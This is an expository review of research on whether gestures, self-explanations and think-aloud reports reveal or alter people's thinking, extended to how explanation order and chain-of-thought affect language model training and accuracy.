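Suppose a child can express ideas A and B in speech or gesture but can express C only in gesture. The first model predicts a match whenever the child picks A or B, which is 2/3 of the time, or four explanations out of six. In the second model, the chance that speech and gesture both express A is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The chance for B is the same, so the total chance of a match is 1/3, or two explanations out of six.

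Of the 58 children, 23 were matchers. The first model predicted 20 and the second predicted 10. The test is less demanding than it looks, because the researchers estimated each child's ideas from the same six explanations they used to test the models. But both models had that advantage, and only the first fit the data. Gesture and speech therefore seem to draw on a shared set of ideas, including some that the child can't yet, or at least doesn't, put into words.

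### Do children recognize the ideas they gesture?

Coders might have read too much into the children's pointing and credited them with ideas they didn't have. Garber and colleagues tested this with a task that didn't involve gesture. After 55 fourth-graders had explained their answers, an experimenter wrote solutions on a blackboard and asked the children to rate each one as right (4 points), maybe right (3), maybe wrong (2) or wrong (1). Each solution came from one of the six procedures in the table.

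Eighteen children had expressed at least one of these procedures only in gesture. The researchers excluded one of them, whose ratings made no sense because he preferred procedures he had never expressed to those he had. The ratings of the other 17 depended on how they had expressed each procedure:

| How the child had expressed the procedure | Average rating |
|---|---|
| In speech, with or without gesture | 2.99 |
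| Only in gesture | 2.05 |
| Not at all | 1.55 |

All three differ significantly from one another. Eight children had gestured wrong procedures that they never mentioned, and they also rated these higher than wrong procedures they had never expressed (2.31 against 1.17). This suggests that children weren't simply recognizing good answers, even though many of the gestured procedures were correct.

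This is good evidence that the coders had identified something real. But the children still tended to reject the ideas they gestured, only less strongly than the others, since an average of 2.05 is close to "maybe wrong". Garber and colleagues conclude that such knowledge lies between implicit and explicit, which seems fair. They also acknowledge that they showed only that the children *didn't* put these ideas into words, not that they couldn't.

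Another possibility is that gesturing made the matching solutions seem more acceptable to the children. They gestured before they rated the solutions, and gesturing can give children new ideas. Having some children rate the solutions first would help to settle this.

### An active idea that doesn't determine the answer

A child might think of the second idea only when an adult asks for an explanation. To test this, Goldin-Meadow, Nusbaum, Garber and Church (1993) had children solve equivalence problems while remembering lists of words. Doing both should be harder for a child who is considering two procedures at once.

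Mismatchers and matchers both got almost none of the mathematics problems right, but the mismatchers remembered fewer words. They appeared to be working harder to get the same wrong answers. The researchers concluded that the second idea was already active and taking up working memory while the children solved the problems.

This evidence is indirect because the children were not assigned to be mismatchers, and children who are unsure of a concept might find the problems more tiring for some other reason. But if the interpretation is correct, an idea can take up mental effort without determining the answer. Researchers who find information in a language model's activations likewise need to know whether the model uses it to produce its answer.

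### Bringing out ideas by asking for gestures

In these studies, children gestured only if they felt like it. Jarrett (2007), in *Gesturing unlocks children's maths skills*, describes two experiments in which Sara Broaders and colleagues told some children to gesture. In the first, 106 children aged nine and ten explained their answers to equivalence problems, and the experimenters later told some of them to gesture while they explained. These children still got the problems wrong, but their gestures now conveyed strategies they hadn't mentioned before, many of them appropriate. For example, sweeping a palm under the left side of the equation and then the right indicated that the sides should be equal.

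The second experiment tested whether this helped children learn. Seventy children were told either to gesture or not to gesture while they explained their answers, and then they had a lesson. On the final test, those who had gestured solved an average of 1.5 more problems than those who hadn't.

This is better evidence of causation than the earlier studies provide, because the experimenters controlled who gestured. But having to keep their hands still might again have handicapped one group. Only a third group, free to gesture or not, would show how much of the difference came from each instruction.

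Broaders and colleagues think that gesturing brought out knowledge the children already had. But moving their hands might instead have led the children to come up with the strategies. A child who has to gesture at an equation must point somewhere, and pointing to each side in turn could prompt the thought that the sides should be equal. The children benefited either way, but anyone using gestures as evidence of what a person already knew needs to know whether asking for a gesture reveals the idea or creates it.

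### Two modalities or two formats?

Mismatches might predict learning because they involve two *modalities*, the hands and the voice, or because they involve two *formats*, the fixed categories of language and the continuous, pictorial form of gesture. Speech and gesture always differ in both ways, so studies of people who speak can't separate the two explanations.

People who sign use their hands for both language and gesture. In 2012, Goldin-Meadow, Shield and colleagues gave equivalence problems to nine- and ten-year-olds who used American Sign Language, none of whom could solve them at first, and then taught the children in the same language. Some children signed one idea while gesturing another, and the more often they had done this before the lesson, the better they did afterward.

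So the two ideas don't have to be expressed with different parts of the body. Goldin-Meadow infers that the two formats matter. The experiment with signers doesn't prove this by itself, since having any two ideas at once might be enough. But a 1999 study by Church suggests that having two ideas isn't enough. Church compared three ways of predicting which children would learn conservation: how often they mismatched, how often they gave two strategies in speech for one problem, and how many strategies they mentioned overall. Each predicted learning on its own. When Church put all three into one statistical model, only mismatching still predicted learning.

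### How far can the inference go?

Not every study has found the effect. In 1991, Stone, Webb and Mahootian asked 15-year-olds to work out what makes rods bend, a task that requires testing one factor at a time. Mismatches were common, but they didn't reliably predict learning. Among the teenagers who didn't already know this method, 53% of mismatchers and 44% of matchers used it after training, which is not a significant difference.

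Perry and colleagues responded that Stone's team had counted mismatches differently. The 1988 study calculated them as a share of *all* a child's explanations, while Stone's team ignored explanations that had no meaningful gesture. When Perry and colleagues applied the second method to their own 1988 data, their effect disappeared too. The first two rows below come from their reanalysis, and the third follows from it by arithmetic:

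| How the children are classified | Mismatchers who succeeded | Matchers who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 8 of 13 (62%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Counting only explanations with gesture | 9 of 17 (53%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| Original method, leaving out children who never gestured | 8 of 13 (62%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |

Seven of the 37 children never gestured, and the totals imply that none of them succeeded. The original method counts them as matchers, which lowers the matchers' success rate. Perry and colleagues reasonably defend the method on the grounds that an explanation given only in words contains one idea, so it is evidence that the child isn't considering two. But without these seven children, the difference between the groups is no longer statistically significant. Part of the famous result may reflect a difference between children who gesture and children who don't, though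 with so few children it is hard to tell.

Perry and colleagues also argued that Stone's training may have been the wrong kind. In Perry's research, mismatchers had an advantage after a lesson on the principle of equivalence, but not after one that taught a procedure for getting the answer. Mismatches may therefore predict who will understand a new principle, rather than who will learn in general. But Perry and colleagues didn't reanalyze the teenagers' data, so they only offered reasons why Stone's team might have missed an effect.

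Since then, researchers have found that mismatches predict learning in other subjects and age groups. Many of these studies come from Goldin-Meadow and people who have worked with her. An exception is a 2004 study by Pine, Lufkin and Messer, which Seccia and Goldin-Meadow (2024) describe in *Gestures can help children learn mathematics*. Children tried to balance wooden beams, some of which had more blocks at one end. About a third of the children produced mismatches, such as saying that a beam balanced "because it is in the middle" while miming weight at one end. These children were more likely to improve. The pattern is therefore probably real, but the 62% and 25% from 1988 are a poor estimate of its size.

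People with no training in coding read the gestures in much the same way as coders do, which makes the coders' judgment less of a concern. In 1997, Alibali and colleagues showed videos of children's explanations to 20 teachers and 20 undergraduates. One boy had put 18 in the blank in 5 + 6 + 7 = __ + 7 and said he had added the numbers on the left, but he pointed only at the 5 and the 6. One teacher remarked that the 5 and the 6 belonged in the blank. Teachers were more likely to mention a strategy if the child had gestured it than if the child hadn't expressed it at all, so they weren't just describing their own way of solving the problem.

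When eight teachers watched children explain their answers and then taught them individually, they offered a wider range of strategies to the children who had produced mismatches. In real classrooms, mismatchers might therefore learn more partly because they get better lessons. Researchers can rule this out by giving every child the same lesson, but not by looking at a teacher's records of who learned what.

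Speech and gesture can both be wrong, so a mismatch is not always a sign of hidden correct knowledge. For example, a child can say she added the numbers up to the equals sign while pointing at all four numbers, which are two different wrong procedures. Seccia and Goldin-Meadow note that children who do this are also ready to learn. A teacher can therefore infer from a mismatch that a child is considering more than one idea, but has to look at what the child gestured to find out whether either idea is right.

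### Solution times as evidence

Head movements can also be evidence of what people leave unsaid. In a 1976 study of balance scales, Robert Siegler found that many five- and eight-year-olds followed the same rule, that the side with more weight goes down. The eight-year-olds learned more from instruction. Their head movements had suggested that they were noticing how far the weights were from the center, and a follow-up test confirmed that they took in distance while the younger children didn't.

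Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discoveries*, compared children's explanations with their solution times instead of their gestures. They gave German second-graders problems such as 18 + 24 − 24. Adding 24 and then subtracting it takes a child many seconds, but a child who sees that the 24s cancel can answer almost at once. After each problem, the experimenters asked the child how they had solved it.

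Nearly 90% of the children began answering too quickly to have done the arithmetic while still saying they had done it. They reported the shortcut only later. In this report's terms, their explanations were unfaithful, because they described a method the children hadn't used and left out the one that produced the answer. The girl's disagreement was different, because she left out an idea she hadn't used.

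The children may have failed to report the shortcut because they weren't aware of it, as Siegler and Stern believe, or because they thought skipping the arithmetic was cheating and didn't want to admit it. Their speed can't show which explanation is right. Speed also reveals less than a gesture does about what a child was thinking. A fast answer shows that the child didn't do the full calculation, but the researchers could identify the shortcut only because they had designed problems with one obvious way to be fast.

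## Does explaining something to oneself cause learning?

In most of the studies of mismatches, an adult asked children to explain their answers in order to find out what they were thinking. Research on self-explanation tests whether explaining also changes what a person thinks. To count as a self-explanation, a remark has to go beyond the material, for example by giving a reason or linking two facts. Rereading a sentence aloud or listing the steps of a solution doesn't count.

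### Good students explain more

Chi, Bassok and colleagues (*Self explanations*, 1989) recorded eight college students talking as they studied worked examples in mechanics. The examples gave the steps of each solution but not the reasons for them. The four students who later solved the most problems (82% on average) had produced 15.3 self-explanations per example, compared with 2.8 for the other four, who solved 46%.

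Explaining may have caused the better scores, or the two may again share a common cause. A student who already understands mechanics, or who is more able or more interested, will find it easier both to explain an example and to solve the next problem. To rule this out, researchers have to get people who wouldn't otherwise explain to do so.

### Asking students to explain

In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) had 24 eighth graders read a 101-sentence passage about the circulatory system. They asked 14 students to explain each sentence after reading it and the other 10 to read the passage twice. From pretest to posttest, the students who explained gained 32 percentage points and the others gained 22. On the hardest questions, which required inferences that the passage didn't spell out, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points.

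The students who explained took 2 hours and 5 minutes on average, and the others took 1 hour and 6 minutes, even though the second reading was meant to equalize study time. The experimenter also stopped the explainers at 22 points to ask what a part of the system was for. The passage stated the purpose of only half of these parts, and many of the hardest test questions depended on working out a purpose. So the extra gain could partly be due to the additional time or the experimenter's questions.

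Another flaw may have made the experiment underestimate the effect of explaining. An experimenter can keep people from gesturing but not from explaining things silently to themselves. Two of the ten students who weren't asked to explain the passage drew 21 and 17 diagrams. Among the students who explained aloud, only those who explained a great deal drew that many, so these two were probably explaining the passage to themselves. The experiment therefore measured the effect of being asked to explain rather than the effect of explaining.

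### What is left when the other group works as hard?

In 2018, Bisra and colleagues pooled 69 comparisons covering 5,917 learners. Nearly all the experiments assigned learners at random. Learners prompted to explain scored, on average, 0.55 standard deviations higher than unprompted learners. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average prompted learner ahead of about 71% of unprompted ones.

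That settles whether prompting people to explain causes learning. It does. But it might work only because it makes people spend longer on the material or think harder about it. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists Bisra's results by what the comparison group did and by how long it took:

| Comparison group | Advantage of explaining (standard deviations) | Number of comparisons |
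|---|---|---|
| Did only the basic task | 0.67 | 41 |
| Received an explanation from the instructor | 0.35 | 6 |
| Used another learning strategy | 0.30 | 7 |
| Spent less time than the explainers | 0.72 | 16 |
| Spent the same time as the explainers | 0.41 | 5 |

Explaining has an advantage in every row, but its advantage over another strategy is less than half its advantage over no extra activity. The difference between the last two rows isn't statistically significant. That is only weak evidence that time doesn't matter, because just five comparisons were time-matched and 47 of the 69 didn't report how long each group took.

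Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found smaller effects in 26 published experiments. Immediately after the lesson, explaining gave an advantage of 0.28 for carrying out procedures, 0.33 for understanding concepts and 0.46 for adapting procedures to unfamiliar problems. In the few experiments that tested people again after a week or more, only the advantage on unfamiliar problems was still statistically significant, at 0.32.

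Rittle-Johnson has also run experiments with equivalence problems like the ones in the gesture studies. In one, some children explained why answers were right or wrong, while others used the time to solve more problems. The children who explained did slightly better, but only on some parts of the test. In two other experiments, the children first learned what the equal sign means, and explaining then gave them no advantage over extra practice.

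Explaining something to oneself seems to have its own effect on learning, perhaps a third of a standard deviation, but other demanding activities can provide much of the same benefit.

### How explaining could help

Explaining can fill gaps in the material. The passage on circulation stated that the septum divides the heart lengthwise, but not why that is useful. One student explained that it is like a wall, "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up". In the 1994 study, 41% of self-explanations combined a sentence with earlier ones, and 30% combined it with common sense or background knowledge. *The Content of Self-Explanations*, a reanalysis of the 1989 physics study, also describes students using explanations to fill gaps in their understanding.

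If self-explanation helped only by filling in missing information, students would learn just as much when an instructor supplied it. The evidence is mixed. Bisra's pooled results favor self-explanation over instructor explanation, with an effect size of 0.35, but Rittle-Johnson and colleagues report that mathematics students learned about as much from an instructor's explanation, which can take considerably less time.

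Explaining can also expose a mistaken idea of how something works. One student in the 1994 study first thought that the heart itself cleans the blood and replenishes its oxygen. Someone who believes this can read a sentence about the lungs without noticing a problem, but will find it harder to explain what the lungs are for. The four students who explained the most all finished with a correct model of the circulation, and many of the others didn't. But nobody assigned those four to explain so much, so this comparison has the same weakness as the 1989 study.

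Williams and Lombrozo make a third proposal in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (2010). They argue that a satisfying explanation treats a fact as an instance of a general pattern, so trying to explain something makes people look for patterns. Unlike the other two proposals, this one predicts that explaining will sometimes make people learn less.

### When the pattern has exceptions

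*The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) tested that prediction with 240 adults, who learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two types, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had a different color, so people could memorize which type went with each color. Each also had a feature suited to a hot or a cold climate, such as "drives on glaciers". For some people, climate predicted the type of every vehicle, while for others two vehicles were exceptions.

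On each trial, people guessed a vehicle's type, saw the right answer and then had seven seconds to study the vehicle. Some had to explain aloud why it might belong to that type. The rest said whatever they were thinking, so both groups were talking.

When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of explainers never sorted all ten vehicles correctly in 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the pattern was reliable, explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference wasn't significant. With either kind of pattern, explainers were more likely to report the climate rule afterward and less likely to mention the colors.

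In the second experiment, 164 people had to learn which of ten individuals often gave to charity. This time the comparison group expected to explain the behavior later, which should have made them about as likely as the explaining group to believe that an explanation existed. Explaining again led to more errors when the patterns had exceptions, particularly on the exceptions.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that explaining just makes people try harder, because extra effort or attention should have helped them learn the exceptions. But Williams and colleagues couldn't check whether people's explanations mentioned the patterns that misled them, because a computer error destroyed nearly all the voice recordings.

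### The present answer and the next one

Everyone in the vehicle experiment gave an answer *before* explaining. Someone who called the blue vehicle a Kez, learned that it was a Dax and then explained why had already answered, so the explanation can't have caused that answer. It could change the answer in the next round, and the results show that explaining did change later answers:

answer 1 → explanation → answer 2

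A post-hoc rationalization can therefore cause a later answer even though it did not cause the answer it was given to explain.

What people explain also matters. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which Siegler had five-year-olds attempt a series of problems. Some then explained why the correct answer was correct, some explained their own answer before finding out whether it was right, and some explained nothing. Children who explained correct answers went on to solve substantially more problems than those who explained their own answers, who did no better than those who explained nothing. Many of the children's own answers were wrong, so explaining them meant justifying mistakes.

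Expecting to explain an answer could affect the answer, even though an explanation given afterwards can't. A person who knows they will be asked to explain may think more carefully before answering. A language model told to justify its answer has that instruction in its input when it answers, so the instruction could affect the answer too.

### Training models on explanations

An explanation a model writes stays in its input only for the rest of the conversation. To have a lasting effect, it has to change the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. The weights change during training but not during ordinary use.

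In *fine-tuning*, developers give a trained model examples of the output they want and adjust its weights to make each token of that output more probable. If the output is a verdict followed by a reason, the model produces the verdict first, so the reason can't affect it. But the same weights produce both, so adjusting them to make the reason more probable can also change the model's later verdicts.

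By 2023, researchers were training small models on explanations written by larger ones. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, studied why this works when the explanation comes after the answer. They trained a small model to label users' requests as safe or unsafe, and varied what followed the label in the training examples. A larger model wrote the explanations.

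| Text after the verdict in training | Accuracy on new requests |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% |
| A reason written for some other request | 80.3% |
| A reason written for another request with the same verdict | 81.1% |
| The reason written for this request | 82.7% |

The uninformative sentence didn't help, though it was as long as an average reason, so extra length can't explain the gain. Only reasons that fitted the request gave the full benefit. Reasons taken from other requests gave part of it, and Alderete and colleagues can't fully explain why.

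The four-point gain is probably a little too high. It came from models trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. When the researchers trained all the weights, adding reasons gained only 1.3 points, which wasn't quite significant. The model trained on verdicts alone also improved by 1.7 points when they halved the size of its training steps, but they didn't try the same change with reasons included.

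People supplied the verdicts, and these models learned from reasons for them. Similarly, Siegler's more successful children explained answers they knew to be correct. A model that learned to defend its own mistakes might not benefit.

### Explanations before the answer

An explanation written before an answer can make that answer better or worse. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, trained models to predict from health records who would develop dementia within five years. They scored each model by how often it would rank a randomly chosen person who developed dementia above a randomly chosen person who did not, so chance is 0.5.

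Two language models scored highest when trained on answers followed by explanations, and lowest when the same explanations came before the answers. Qwen3-8B scored 0.788 with explanations after the answers, 0.771 with answers alone and 0.676 with explanations first. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.814, 0.782 and 0.738 under the same three conditions.

A clinical expert judged the explanations accurate and faithful to the records, so poor explanations don't seem to be the reason. But the model that wrote them had been given each person's outcome, so every answer in training followed an explanation that already pointed to it. For a new patient, the trained model has to write an explanation without being given the outcome, and a mistaken explanation can then lead it to a wrong prediction. Su and colleagues favor this account, and it fits their results well. They didn't run the more direct test of editing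 individual explanations to see whether the predictions changed.

If they are right, the written reasoning drove the predictions and made them worse. So showing that a model depends on its reasoning does not show that the reasoning is good.

Other recent results on order vary:

- In *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026), a small model that answers questions about videos improved markedly when explanations followed the answers in training, and got worse when they came first.
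- *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which concerns the training of video generators, reports almost identical scores for the two orders (55.31 with the explanation first, 55.44 with it last). Both beat answers alone, at 53.30. Explanations borrowed from other examples scored 52.47.
- In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), which used prompts instead of training, GPT-4 mostly did better when it answered first. The order made no significant difference to Gemini-1.5.

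Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, tested two models on judging whether a sentence matched a picture. Before fine-tuning, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B scored 79.2 on a 100-point accuracy measure for recognizing contradictions when it explained first, and 52.1 when it answered first. LLaVA-1.5-7B did better answering first (75.6 against 62.4). After fine-tuning on explanations in both orders, both models scored above 83 either way, and the gap between the orders shrank to three points or less.

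If a written explanation drives a model's answer, moving it after the answer should change some answers, so stable answers suggest that the explanation only accompanies them. Liang and colleagues instead suggest that if explanations reflect a model's real reasoning, its answers should hardly depend on whether it explains before or after answering. That may be true of an explanation that accurately reports a process elsewhere in the network.

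Most of these experiments involve small models choosing among a few labels, which a model can often do without writing anything first. The results may not carry over to tasks like long multiplication, where a model needs its written partial products.

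## Does thinking aloud alter the thinking it records?

Prompting people to explain things changes what they learn, so their explanations are a poor guide to how they would have thought unprompted. Thinking aloud demands less because people don't have to justify what they say. But think-aloud recordings are good evidence of silent thinking only if talking doesn't change how people think.

In the 1970s, many psychologists dismissed recordings of people thinking aloud as introspection, which they thought could suggest ideas but not confirm them. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon defended the recordings with a theory of how people produce such reports.

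### What people can say about their own thinking

According to the theory, whatever a person is attending to sits in short-term memory, which holds only a few familiar items, perhaps four. New items push out old ones. Some also enter long-term memory, which holds far more but takes longer to search. People can report what is in short-term memory now or what they later retrieve from long-term memory, but they can only guess at steps that never passed through short-term memory.

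An adult who adds 3 and 4 recalls the answer directly and so has no steps to report. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 has to keep several numbers in mind, such as a carried 3 and the partial product 315, and can say each one aloud.

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization by how much extra work the speaking requires:

| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Predicted effect |
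|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says words that are already in mind | Voicing the partial products of a multiplication | None |
| 2 | Puts something nonverbal into words | Describing a mental image | Slower, but otherwise much the same |
| 3 | Selects, infers or explains | Giving a reason for every move in a puzzle | The thinking itself may change |

Plain thinking aloud covers Levels 1 and 2, and it doesn't sound much like an explanation. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) give the example of someone multiplying 24 by 36, who says things like "carry the 2", "fourteen" and "one forty four". Self-explanation belongs to Level 3, and Ericsson and Simon cite its benefits for students as support for their theory.

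Several older experiments fit the theory's prediction about reactivity, shown in the last column of the table. In 1973, Karpf had 40 people think aloud while they learned which feature distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 people do the same in silence. Both groups solved about as many problems, but the talkers took about 50% longer. In 1962, Gagné and Smith gave people a Level 3 task, stating a reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi. They needed fewer moves and later did better on a harder version. Wilder and Harvey then found that giving the reasons silently helped just as much, so the improvement came from having to find reasons.

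The theory also predicts what reports will leave out, for three reasons:

- People never attended to it. Recognizing a face or recalling a familiar fact leaves only the result in short-term memory. Practice can make other tasks automatic in the same way, so an expert may have less to report than a beginner.
- They attended to it but didn't say it. People tend to fall silent when a task becomes demanding.
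- They attended to it and then forgot it. This mainly affects *retrospective* reports, which people give after they have finished.

A recording is therefore likely to be thinnest where the thinking is either very easy or very hard.

The theory can be hard to refute. Ericsson and Simon propose using the effect of talking on performance as a clue to how people do a task. This is reasonable, but it lets a defender answer any contrary result by saying the task must have required more than Level 2.

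### Ninety-four comparisons with silence

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked while they worked with people who worked silently. Plain thinking aloud had almost no relationship with performance, with a correlation of −.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than silent people. All kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

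This is close to what the theory predicts. Ericsson co-wrote both the theory and the meta-analysis, but other researchers with no obvious stake in the result ran many of the experiments. A bigger problem is that an average near zero can hide real effects, because gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others.

### Gains on one task, losses on another

That had already happened in an experiment reported in *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989), which gave 24 students four tasks. In one, students chose between gambles such as a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30. They were supposed to pick the one with the higher expected payoff, which meant multiplying in their heads (here $2.21 against $2.32). The other tasks were adding three three-digit numbers, solving anagrams, and completing visual patterns from an intelligence test.

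| Task | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Average time, silent → aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Up 20 percentage points | 33.8 → 41.2 seconds |
| Mental addition | Down 14 points | 14.8 → 15.9 seconds |
| Anagrams | No significant change | 14.2 → 20.4 seconds |
| Visual patterns | No significant change | 35.8 → 38.4 seconds |

Across all four tasks together, thinking aloud made no significant difference to accuracy.

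Ericsson and Simon could explain the addition result. They had warned that talking might disrupt tasks that put a heavy load on short-term memory, and someone adding large numbers has to keep rehearsing partial results. The gambles are harder to explain, because numbers are easy to say and the students only had to report their thoughts. Russo and colleagues suggest that students usually took shortcuts to avoid tedious multiplication, but multiplied properly when someone was listening. They call this speculation, but it is plausible. If so, the recordings captured a more careful method than the students would have used in silence.

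The size of these effects is uncertain. Each student did each task under only one condition, so every accuracy figure comes from 270 answers by six people. The analysis accounted for some students being better overall, but not for a student being unusually good at one task, such as mental multiplication.

In other conditions, students worked silently and reported their thoughts immediately afterward. When they could see only their answers, they made fewer statements than students who thought aloud, from 25% fewer on addition to 74% fewer on the visual patterns, presumably because they had forgotten the rest. When they could see the original addition problem again, they made more statements than the students who thought aloud (13.3 per problem against 10.1). Russo and colleagues suspect fabrication. Many students were probably redoing the sum and reporting the new steps as memories. But nobody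 had a perfect record of the original thinking, so some of the extra statements could be accurate reports of thoughts that the students thinking aloud hadn't voiced.

Accuracy also changed in some of these conditions, even though the students gave their answers before they said anything. They knew they would have to report their thoughts, so the expectation alone may have changed how they worked.

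### Problems that need a sudden insight

A man dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to the hospital, where the doctor says, "This child is my son!" People who get stuck on this riddle usually realize all at once that the doctor is the boy's mother, rather than working it out step by step. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, argued that solving such *insight problems* depends on memory searches that people can't put into words. Talking might direct attention to the thoughts they can put into words, and so make the others less likely to surface.

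Schooler had already found something similar with faces. In a 1990 study with Engstler-Schooler, people who described a face they had seen were worse at recognizing it later. The two researchers called this *verbal overshadowing*.

In the first insight experiment, students worked on each problem for two minutes and then stopped for 90 seconds. Some wrote down how they had been trying to solve it, while others did a crossword. The writers solved 35.6% of the problems and the crossword group solved 45.8%. The crossword might have helped by giving people a rest, so a second experiment added a group that worked without interruption. This group solved 51.2%, the crossword group 47.5% and the writers 37.3%, which suggests that writing made students worse at solving the problems.

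These results don't contradict Ericsson and Simon, because asking people to describe their strategies is a Level 3 request, but the next two experiments do. Students received standard think-aloud instructions, which told them to say whatever crossed their minds without planning it. Thinking aloud reduced success on insight problems but had no effect on ordinary logic problems of similar difficulty. When Schooler and colleagues repeated this with new students, thinking aloud lowered the share of insight problems solved by 35 percentage points, while the difference on ordinary problems was less than two points.

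The 35 points probably overstate the effect, because the researchers used only three insight problems and chose the ones on which writing had the largest effect in the earlier experiments. Another result complicates their explanation. Among students who were told that they might need to abandon their first approach, talking reduced success by 29 points on ordinary problems and 22 points on insight problems. Schooler and colleagues suggest that this hint made people treat every problem as if it needed an insight. That could be true, but they hadn't predicted it.

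Ericsson (2002) replied that verbal overshadowing fits the original theory, which recommends letting people express their thoughts freely. This answers the experiments on faces and written strategies, where people had to produce a description, but it is less convincing for the last two insight experiments. In those, the experimenters prompted anyone who was silent for more than 15 seconds. A defender of the theory could argue that these prompts may have interrupted people just before an insight, when they often go quiet.

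Later research supports the effect on face recognition more clearly than the effect on insight problems. In 2014, a large group of laboratories repeated the face experiment. Describing the face lowered recognition by about 16 percentage points when people wrote the description 20 minutes after seeing the face, and by about 4 points when they wrote it immediately. In *Verbalization and Problem Solving* (2010), Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty found that thinking aloud harmed performance more on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but no more on insight problems than on others. Talking may therefore interfere most when people have to translate their thoughts into words, whether or not the answer arrives suddenly.

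### Larger studies since 2023

Think-aloud studies used to be small because transcribing and coding the recordings took so long. Software now does much of this work. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, recruited 700 people to play the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For example, one solution for 2, 3, 4 and 6 is 6 × 4 × (3 − 2). The researchers asked 640 of the participants to think aloud and gave the other 60 no such instruction.

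On the same problems, the think-aloud group solved 49% and the control group 53%, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = .067). The think-aloud group also took longer, 125.1 seconds against 117.7. Each problem had a three-minute limit, so their slower pace alone could have kept them from solving some problems.

Wurgaft and colleagues also checked whether talking changed *which* problems people found hard, as it might if it led them to use a different method. Across problems, success rates correlated at .83 between two random halves of the think-aloud group and at .79 between the think-aloud and control groups, which is not significantly lower. This is good evidence against a large change in method, but with only 60 people in the control group, the study could have missed a modest one.

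In 1,240 of the 6,400 attempts, the recording contained nothing relevant to the game, even though the software reminded people to speak if they had been too quiet for 20 seconds.

Two other recent studies found little reactivity:

- *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) used trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. In two experiments with 201 people in total, those who thought aloud did about as well as a control group.
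- Garg, Shelat and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the black box*, had people let their minds wander, either aloud or silently. In the first of two experiments, with 111 people, only three of 21 qualities of thought and one of 18 topics differed. The topic was love and sex, and one of the qualities was how private the thoughts were. Schooler was among the researchers, so this result comes partly from a critic of the method.

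The largest collection of recordings can't show whether thinking aloud alters thinking. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* (2025) analyzed 44,038 transcripts of people making risky choices. Language models using the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic psychological models did. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) also studied risky choices, using language models to search for a theory of how each person decides. Adding think-aloud transcripts to the data led to a different type of theory for 69.4% of participants.

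Both results show that the transcripts contain information about how people choose. But what people say could predict their choices equally well whether it drives those choices or only accompanies them. Researchers need a silent comparison group to find out whether talking changes the choices. The comparison is especially important for risky choices, because Russo's students changed the most on gambles.

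### Tasks where chain-of-thought makes models worse

The tasks on which talking hurts people's performance may help predict where chain-of-thought hurts a model's, although making a model answer without a chain-of-thought isn't the same as silencing a person.

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models with and without chain-of-thought on six tasks from psychology. People do worse on these tasks when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words.

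| Task | Why deliberation may hurt people | Effect of chain-of-thought on models |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string of letters fits a hidden grammar | People pick up the pattern without being able to state it | Large drops in several models |
| Recognizing a face | Faces are hard to describe | Lower scores in all six models |
| Learning categories that have exceptions | Explaining favors general rules | Much slower learning in all three models |
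| Spotting a logical contradiction | Explaining how both statements could be true makes the conflict harder to see | Mixed, with some large gains |
| Judging how water behaves in tilted cups | Imagining the movement works better than words | No significant change |
| Choosing the best of four apartments | There are too many facts to remember | Mostly better |

In the grammar task, a model saw 15 strings that followed the same hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them too. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Across 4,400 problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% without chain-of-thought to 64.4% with it, and Claude 3 Opus's fell from 70.7% to 62.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed.

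Liu and colleagues' headline figure is a larger drop of 36.3 percentage points, but it compares GPT-4o answering directly (94.0% on a subset of the problems) with a different model, o1-preview (57.7%), whose built-in reasoning they couldn't turn off. The models may differ in other ways, so GPT-4o's own drop of 23 points is better evidence.

In the face task, models had to find the same person among five pictures of people who all fitted one description, including age group, eye color and hair. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 66.0% to 54.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only three points from 97.8%. The two weakest models scored below the 20% expected from guessing even without chain-of-thought, so their small drops mean little.

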